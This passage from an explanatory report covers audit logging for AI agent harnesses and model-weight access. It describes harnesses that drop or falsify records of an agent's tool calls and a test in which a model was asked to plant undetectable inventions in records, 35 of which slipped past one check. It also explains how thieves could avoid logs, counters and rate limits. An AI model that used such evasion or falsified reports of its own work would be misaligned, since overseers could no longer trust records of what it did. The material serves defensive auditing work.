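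The most interesting gaps were not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, or included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, the harness refused the reply and asked for another, but saved neither the reply nor the refusal. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 unmodified runs had such gaps, and the records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. SWE-agent had refused 35 of these, and the other two remain unexplained. The gaps therefore mostly hide actions that the model attempted but did not complete, which matter to an investigator who wants to know whether an agent tried to do something forbidden.

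Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. The researchers made one small change in a copy of each of 115 records and asked readers whether someone had altered the record:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

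Gemini's high score is less impressive because it also flagged two in five of the clean records as suspicious. The changes had been repaired over several rounds to make them hard to spot, so cruder forgeries might be easier to catch.

### A ledger outside the harness

The second record in the study is a ledger that a separate process writes at two points no harness can avoid. The process logs every request and reply at the connection to the model, and every program that starts and every file that changes on the computer where the agent works. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry, so cryptography still protects this record from later changes.

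A program then splits the ledger and the harness's record into units, such as one reply or one tool output, and compares them. It reports a unit that appears only in the ledger as an omission, and one that appears only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite. Each record format needs a splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. The comparison found all 28 of aider's false records.

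Dai and colleagues then tried altered copies of other records:

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on which the researchers developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable in this test |
| Held-out runs with a different model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Runs with a third company's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
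| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The second row needs caution because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. Without those exemptions, almost a third of the clean records would have caused a false alarm. Most of these 37 false alarms would have occurred because the last output of a run never goes back to the model, so it has no counterpart in that part of the ledger. The third row is better evidence because the researchers committed to the rules and exemptions before the runs. The comparison also reported omissions in 15 of those 84 clean records, but these were real gaps in SWE-agent's logging.

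To test whether the program produced few false alarms only because it rarely flags anything, the researchers used it to compare 199 clean records with the ledger of a run on a different task. It flagged all 199.

### Attacks on the ledger

The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and the ledger and asked it to add one invention to each of 100 records without being detected. The program caught all 65 inventions that used newly written text. It missed the other 35, which repeated something the model had really said elsewhere in the run, because it checked only whether a unit appeared in the ledger at all. A stricter version that lets each ledger entry account for only one unit caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The auditor could make the same mistake with weights if she accepts any logged read of the right file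 as a match, because one logged read can then account for two real ones.

In another test, a modified harness told the model that a failing test had passed, and this false result entered the ledger with the rest of the conversation. The ledger process had also recorded the test's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed, on the computer itself. Comparing the exit codes with the reported results revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and flagged none of the 14 honest runs.

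The harness must not be able to change the ledger, but it is easy to give it access by mistake. In the early runs, the harness inherited the login details for the ledger's database and could have added entries, though none of the five harnesses did. For the runs with fixed rules, the researchers gave the two writers separate accounts and blocked every network route except the one through the logging process. This is another example of complete mediation, and it makes the comparison convincing because the harness has no other way to reach the model.

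Whoever operates the ledger could still rewrite it. As a check, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The provider returned only about three quarters of the calls from the two harnesses added later, so an auditor cannot count on a full set. The authors list further limits:

- The ledger process records only the exit code for a run's final output, so the harness can change the text of that output undetected.
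- The comparison does not check the prompts that a harness writes.
- The tests covered five harnesses, fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, and one operator.

### Second records for model weights

A harness has to send every request to a model, which gives the researchers a natural place to put their ledger. Weights can leave a company by many routes, and no single second record covers them all. Four candidates already exist in many data centres:

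| Second record | Who writes it | Copies it could reveal | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage counters | The storage device, under the storage team | Reads beneath the logging software, or while logging was off | Copies from memory, cached files or a removed disk |
| Backup manifests, which list what each backup contains | The backup program, under the backup team | Forgotten backups, and restored copies if the program also records restores | Copies of the backup disks themselves |
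| A cloud provider's own logs and bills | The provider | Requests that the customer's own log lacks | Copying inside the customer's machines or by the provider's staff |
| Counts of bytes leaving the network | Routers, under the network team, or the telecoms carrier at the other end of the line | Any large transfer, including one from a machine's memory | Disks that someone carries out, and very slow transfers |

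The storage counter is the simplest to use. Suppose the log lists 1,000 loads of a one-terabyte model in a week, but the counters on the storage devices show 1,001 terabytes delivered. The extra terabyte needs an explanation. It may be an unlogged load, a repeated transfer after a network error, or a routine check for damaged data, so the company needs to know how much data repeated transfers and checks normally add. A counter that records only a total cannot identify the unlogged read, but it narrows the search to a device and a period.

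A cloud provider's bill can serve as a second record because the provider has its own reason to count requests. AWS warns that the server logs for its S3 storage service are not a complete record of requests, and that a customer's usage reports may include requests missing from the delivered log. S3 can also deliver the same log entry twice, and the duplicate would look like an invented request in a comparison. For the first hour after a customer turns on logging, S3 may log only some requests. The auditor should therefore treat mismatches from that hour as unexplained, not as evidence of concealment.

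How independent these records are depends on whom the auditor suspects. If she suspects a storage administrator, the network team's figures are independent enough, provided the administrator has no account on the routers. If she suspects the company itself, its own counters and manifests add little, because the company can edit them along with the log. She should then get records directly from the cloud provider and the carrier.

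Each second record also creates a new store of sensitive data. Zhao recommends that an organisation name a second writer for every important kind of action and routinely compare the two records, but that the second record hold only the fields needed for the check. For weights, the time, machine, request identifier and number of bytes would usually be enough.

### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are unusually large for a thief to send over a network, and developers have begun to use their size as a defense. In its May 2025 announcement of stronger security, Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. The announcement did not include the figures outsiders would need to estimate how long a theft would take.

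Suppose a group of serving machines sends out a million answers a day, averaging 2,000 bytes each. That is 2 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte of weights equals 500 days of normal traffic. If the company limits the machines to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 125 days to copy the weights, and the byte counter shows five times the normal traffic throughout. If he adds only 5 percent to normal traffic to avoid attention, he needs 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

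A thief who stores each number with a quarter of the usual precision has a smaller copy to send out, which would take about 31 days at full speed, and the resulting model might still be good enough for him. The limit also has to apply to every connection out of the environment, but the company needs at least one fast route for sending weights to new data centres and partners, and a thief who can use that route avoids the limit. The auditor can match each large transfer on that route against a logged and approved one, which is much easier than doing so on a line that carries millions of customers' answers.

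Unlike the access log, the byte counter would record a copy of the weights however the thief got it, as long as the copy travelled over the network. This includes a copy taken from a serving machine's memory. The counter is therefore probably the most valuable of the four second records against a remote intruder, but it would miss a copy that an employee carried out on a disk.

### Estimating what both records missed

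Comparing two incomplete records can give a rough estimate of how many events are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the access log has 940 reads of the weights for March and the storage counter has 1,000. The counter has to list reads individually for this purpose. The auditor matches the two lists and finds 900 reads in both:

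```
                     in the counter    not in the counter
in the log                900                  40
not in the log            100                   ?
```

The log contains 900 of the 1,000 reads that the counter recorded, so its estimated coverage is 90 percent. If that share also holds for the reads that the counter missed, then the 40 in the log are 90 percent of about 44, and about 4 reads escaped both records. The general formula multiplies the two mismatches and divides by the overlap:

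```
missed by both  =  40 x 100 / 900  =  4.4
estimated total =  940 x 1,000 / 900  =  1,044
```

This assumes that the 40 unmatched log entries record real reads. If they all record failed reads, the counter missed none of the real reads in the log, and the estimate falls to zero. The auditor therefore has to investigate the mismatches before she calculates the estimate.

The estimate also assumes that the two records fail independently, so that a read missing from one is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. But records often fail together. If both send their entries through the same collection software, a breakdown like Microsoft's in September 2024 removes the same hours from each. Suppose the odds that a read is missing from the log are ten times as high when the counter missed it too. The estimate then rises from 4 to 44 with the same three known numbers, so the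 auditor cannot determine from those numbers which figure is right.

The 90 percent estimate for the log is more reliable than the figure of 4 because it describes reads that the counter recorded. The figure of 4 concerns reads that neither record contains. VanderSloot and colleagues' certificate measurements had the same blind spot.

### Seeded test accesses

The auditor can also create test events. She arranges for someone to read the weights at times she chooses, keeps her own list of these reads, and checks whether each one appears in the log. Her list is complete for the test reads because she arranged them all, but it doesn't cover any other reads.

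Suppose she seeds 100 reads and finds all of them. The log may still miss some reads, because a log that misses 1 percent would pass this test more than a third of the time. To find the largest miss rate p that is reasonably compatible with the result, she asks when a perfect score would become a 1-in-20 event:

```
(1 - p)^100  =  0.05
          p  =  1 - 0.05^(1/100)  =  0.0295
```

She can say with 95 percent confidence that the log misses no more than about 3 percent of such reads. When the log misses none of the tests, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

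The tester's reads have to look like ordinary ones, because if the people who run the log know which reads are hers, they can make sure that those get entries. She should therefore choose the accounts and times herself and tell as few people as possible, although somebody senior has to know, or the first successful test may set off a real investigation.

Her result applies only to the paths she tested. If all 100 reads went through the main storage software, she has learned nothing about restored snapshots or serving machines, where the miss rate could be 100 percent. Dividing the reads among ten paths leaves ten for each, and ten successes by themselves only limit a path's miss rate to about 26 percent. Spreading the tests out is still usually better because logging on a given path tends to be either on or off, so a single test of a forgotten path may reveal more than another hundred on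 the main one.

Seeded tests also find only the failures that somebody thought to test for. *Hearsay* planted hundreds of alterations, but it discovered SWE-agent's missing tool calls by comparing untouched records with the ledger. An auditor who has the resources for both methods should use seeded tests for the paths she knows and routine comparison for faults nobody expected.

### A thief who avoids both records

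Neither estimate gives a thief's chance of escaping notice. Unlike a random reader of the weights, a thief may know which systems keep records and choose a path that avoids them.

Suppose an intruder copies the weights from a serving machine's memory to a disk and takes the disk away. The log and the storage counter contain only the machine's earlier, legitimate load. The auditor's table still has 900, 40 and 100 in it, and her estimate of missing reads would still be about 4 even if he had made 200 copies. That estimate covers reads that are missing from both records by chance, and his copies had no chance of appearing in either. Her 100 seeded reads would also all be in the log, because they took a path on which logging works.

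Adding more second records helps only if they cover something the thief cannot avoid. The byte counter would have forced this thief to carry a disk, so he or an accomplice would have had to enter the building. Door records, cameras and an inventory of disks could then matter more than any digital log. But the argument about two histories with the same records still applies to any set of records that some path avoids entirely. For a claim that every action is logged, Zhao lists only one thing that still cannot be established, which is that no action bypassed every recorded path.

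## What a log with no suspicious entries says about theft

At the end of March, the company's security team searches the access log, finds nothing suspicious, and tells the auditor, "We found no evidence that anyone stole the weights." That statement would be equally true if the log had been empty. It is evidence that nobody stole the weights only to the extent that a theft would have left something in the log for the team to find.

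The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an invented example in its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021). An attacker encrypts a manufacturer's files for ransom. The firm logs all data leaving its network, and the logs show no outward flow during the attack, so its investigators conclude with certainty that the attacker took nothing. In this example, finding no evidence of theft is good evidence that there was none, because the regulators stipulate that the logs cover every flow.

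Real companies seldom know this, and under the EDPB guidelines they should consider the risk that data left "without leaving a trace in the logs". Manatt, a law firm, writes in *EDPB’s New Breach Guidelines Present Additional Challenges for Legal & Security Professionals* that a company without sufficient log data may have to assume that someone accessed the data, even if no forensic evidence proves it.

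### How far a clean log lowers the probability of theft

Let p be the probability, before anyone reads the log, that someone stole the weights during the period. Let c be the probability that a theft would leave an entry that somebody recognises as suspicious. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of theft after a clean log is:

```
         p(1 - c)
  ----------------------
   p(1 - c)  +  (1 - p)
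```

The top line is the chance that a theft happened and nobody recognised it. The bottom line adds the chance that no theft happened.

If 1,000 companies each have a 5 percent chance of theft, we would expect 50 of them to lose their weights. If c is 80 percent, 40 of those 50 find a suspicious entry and 10 have a clean log. The 950 companies that lost nothing also have clean logs. So 10 of the 960 clean logs, or about 1 percent, belong to companies whose weights were stolen.

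| c | Thefts behind a clean log | All clean logs | Probability of theft after a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 | 950.5 | 0.05% |
| 80% | 10 | 960 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 40 | 990 | 4.0% |
| 0% | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

A security team could report "we found no evidence of theft" in both the top and bottom rows. In the top row, this means almost the same as "there was no theft", but in the bottom row the search provides no evidence either way, because every company has a clean log whether or not it lost its weights.

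False alarms make a clean log weaker evidence that nothing was stolen. If a fifth of the companies that lost nothing also find an entry that looks suspicious, only 760 of them have clean logs, and the share of companies with clean logs that had a theft rises from 1.0 percent to 1.3 percent.

The starting probability matters too. Suppose the company raises p to 30 percent after learning that an intruder spent a week on its network. With c at 80 percent, a clean log leaves a 7.9 percent chance of theft, which is higher than the company would have assumed in an ordinary month before checking the log.

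Under Zhao's rules, a claim that nobody stole the weights stays "undecidable" even when c is 99 percent. The auditor can use c to judge how much to worry about the remaining doubt. She will rarely know c precisely, but if her report leaves it out, readers may assume it is close to 100 percent.

### Entries that nobody recognises

c is the probability that a theft leaves an entry multiplied by the probability that somebody recognises that entry. Suppose 90 percent of thefts would leave an entry and the security team would recognise 30 percent of those entries, so c is 27 percent. A clean log then lowers the probability of theft only from 5 to 3.7 percent. If every theft left an entry, a clean log would lower it to 3.6 percent. If the team instead recognised 90 percent of the entries, a clean log would lower it to 1.0 percent, so this company should improve its alerts before it extends its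 logging.

The two probabilities can be far apart, as in the 2023 email intrusion that led Microsoft to widen access to its premium logs. In May and June of that year, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government panel's report, describes log entries called MailItemsAccessed, which record access to a mailbox. The US cybersecurity agency CISA imitated the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating these entries.

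Few if any victims other than the State Department had bought the licence that made these entries available. Microsoft later switched on the logging for the others but could not supply entries from before then. Even a victim with the entries could miss the theft, because the log is large and few organisations analysed it in detail.

The State Department had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that compared the programs reading its mailboxes with those that normally did. It went off on 16 June 2023. The activity could have passed for normal, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. A customer with the same licence but no such alert could have searched its log and honestly reported finding nothing.

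A company could write a similar alert to flag any program or machine that reads its weights for the first time. The alert would not catch a thief who uses the serving system's own account on one of the usual machines.

### Why coverage of ordinary reads overstates c

Comparing the log with a second record, or seeding it with test reads, gives an estimate of how many *ordinary* reads have entries. A thief, however, may choose a path because it leaves no entry. The following figures are invented, and the column for thefts is necessarily a guess:

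| Path | Share of ordinary reads | Share of thefts | Chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main storage | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Restored backup | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Memory of a serving machine | 1% | 40% | 0% |

The log records 98.5 percent of ordinary reads but only 50 percent of thefts. If the team recognises 60 percent of the entries that thefts leave, then c, the chance that a theft is recorded and recognised, is 30 percent, and the chance of theft given a clean log is 3.6 percent. An auditor who used 98.5 percent for c would report 0.08 percent, about 45 times too low.

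Thieves do not always find the best method. An employee who decides to take the weights on his last day may simply download them. In 2023, Storm-0558 used infrastructure that was easier to identify than its earlier networks, apparently because someone had disrupted those. But the Cyber Safety Review Board also reports Microsoft's view that the group deliberately limited its targets, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. An attacker this careful will probably try to find out what the company logs.

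The company could estimate c more directly by hiring testers to steal a dummy file of the same size by any path they choose. If the security team noticed four out of ten attempts, the auditor would learn more about theft from that result than from a thousand test reads through main storage. However, ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and real attackers may be better or worse than the testers.

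### When integrity proofs raise c

An entry also has to survive until somebody reads it. This adds a third factor to c, the one that a Merkle tree improves.

Suppose the auditor is worried about an administrator who can read the weights through main storage and can also edit the log. There is a 90 percent chance that his read leaves an entry, a 50 percent chance that he does not get round to deleting it, and an 80 percent chance that the team recognises an entry that is still there:

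```
without proofs    c = 0.9 x 0.5 x 0.8 = 36%     5% falls to 3.3%
with proofs       c = 0.9 x 1.0 x 0.8 = 72%     5% falls to 1.5%
```

The second line assumes that outsiders hold a checkpoint covering the entry before the thief can delete it. Deleting the entry after that makes a consistency proof fail, which is at least as suspicious as the entry itself. For this thief, the proofs double c.

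If the thief is instead an intruder who copies the weights from a serving machine's memory, the copying leaves no entry, so c is zero with or without the proofs and the probability of theft stays at 5 percent. If the auditor thinks the two kinds of thief are equally likely, the proofs raise c from 18 to 36 percent, which modestly lowers the probability of theft after a clean log, from 4.1 to 3.3 percent.

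Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples* reports that European regulators recommend copying all logs to a central server, possibly with signed or time-stamped entries. These measures also help preserve existing entries, but not if the company deletes them under its own retention policy. Even if the Merkle tree keeps the hashes, nobody can tell from a hash whether the deleted entry was suspicious.

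### The signing key that Storm-0558 obtained

Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes with forged tokens. A token is a short signed statement that a user has logged in, and Microsoft's mail system accepts it if the signature is valid. The forged tokens were signed with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a flaw in the mail system let the same key open organisations' accounts. Microsoft discovered this on 26 June 2023. Somebody had evidently obtained a copy of the key, but in July Microsoft said that how the key was obtained was "a matter of ongoing investigation", according to TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*.

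Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published on 6 September 2023, offered an explanation of the theft. In April 2021 a signing system crashed and saved its memory to a file called a crash dump. Crash dumps should not contain keys, but a timing fault left the signing key in this one, and Microsoft's scans did not detect it. Staff then moved the file from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft wrote that this was "the most probable mechanism", but that because of its log retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

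Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it, though a reader could easily take this account for an established cause with one missing document. Microsoft realised soon after publication that it had no such dump and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November, but did not correct the page until 12 March 2024. The correction also withdrew the claim that moving such files was consistent with standard practice, and said only that Microsoft's rules had not prohibited it at the time. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors and that Storm-0558 had reached it through the engineer's account.

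The board's report came out on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. It found that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft had 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and an attacker with a quantum computer, and was still investigating them nine months later. It had no logs or other evidence that the key had been in a crash dump. Whether the group had obtained other keys was also unresolved. Microsoft told the board that the errors in its September account were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the problem could not judge their own risk.

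If an auditor had asked Microsoft in early June 2023 whether anyone had stolen this key, a search of the logs would presumably have found nothing. Microsoft could truthfully have reported that result while Storm-0558 was using the key to read diplomats' email. It learned of the theft only because the group had to present its tokens to Microsoft's own servers, where a customer noticed the results. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines never has to contact the company's servers, so the company doesn't get this second chance to detect the theft.

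This case illustrates how quickly c can fall as entries expire, though one case cannot establish a general value for c. Suppose the weights have existed for 24 months, a theft was equally likely in each month, and the company keeps its logs for six months. Even if c is 80 percent for a theft in the last six months, it is only 20 percent for the whole period. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. For the 2016 key, that would have meant keeping entries from 2016 until at least 2025. Weights do not expire, so a developer would have to keep its access log for as long as the model is worth stealing.

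### Wording an honest statement

Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies, before anyone reads the records, the policy, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In an invented example, Zhao narrows the claim that "a person approves every external email" to emails with attachments that one agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy. A worksheet then lists the gaps in the records and anything that no record could settle.

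A statement about a clean weight-access log should likewise specify the events, the paths, the period and the second record. It should also describe how the team searched, because the reader cannot otherwise judge the chance of recognition. For the auditor's company, which has a model of one terabyte, it might read:

> From 1 to 31 March 2026 we logged every request to read the weight files of model M through main storage, and every release of their decryption key by the key service. Logging stayed on throughout, and we still hold all the entries. Our analysts compared each entry with the list of approved jobs and found none without an approved job. An automatic alert flagged any program or machine that had not read the weights before. Outside witnesses signed a checkpoint every hour, and the consistency proofs between these checkpoints are valid, so nobody has removed or changed an entry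 since the first checkpoint that covered it. The network team counts the bytes that leave the building, and the log's administrators cannot change its figures. In March we could not account for 20 gigabytes, 2 percent of the model's size, so we think it unlikely that anyone sent a full copy out over the network. These records do not cover copies carried out on a disk, reads at our cloud partner, or decryption with the emergency key, though the seals on that key were intact when our auditor inspected them on 1 April. We found no evidence of theft in these records, but we do not rule out that someone copied the weights another way.

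The company should delete any sentence in its statement that it cannot support. If it turned on read logging on 10 March, the period the statement covers should start on that date. If the company later finds that a sentence was wrong, it should promptly tell everyone who relied on the statement.

The auditor can add her own estimate of c. If she initially put the probability of theft in March at 5 percent, and thinks that between 30 and 60 percent of thefts would have shown up in these records, she can report that the probability is now between about 2 and 4 percent.
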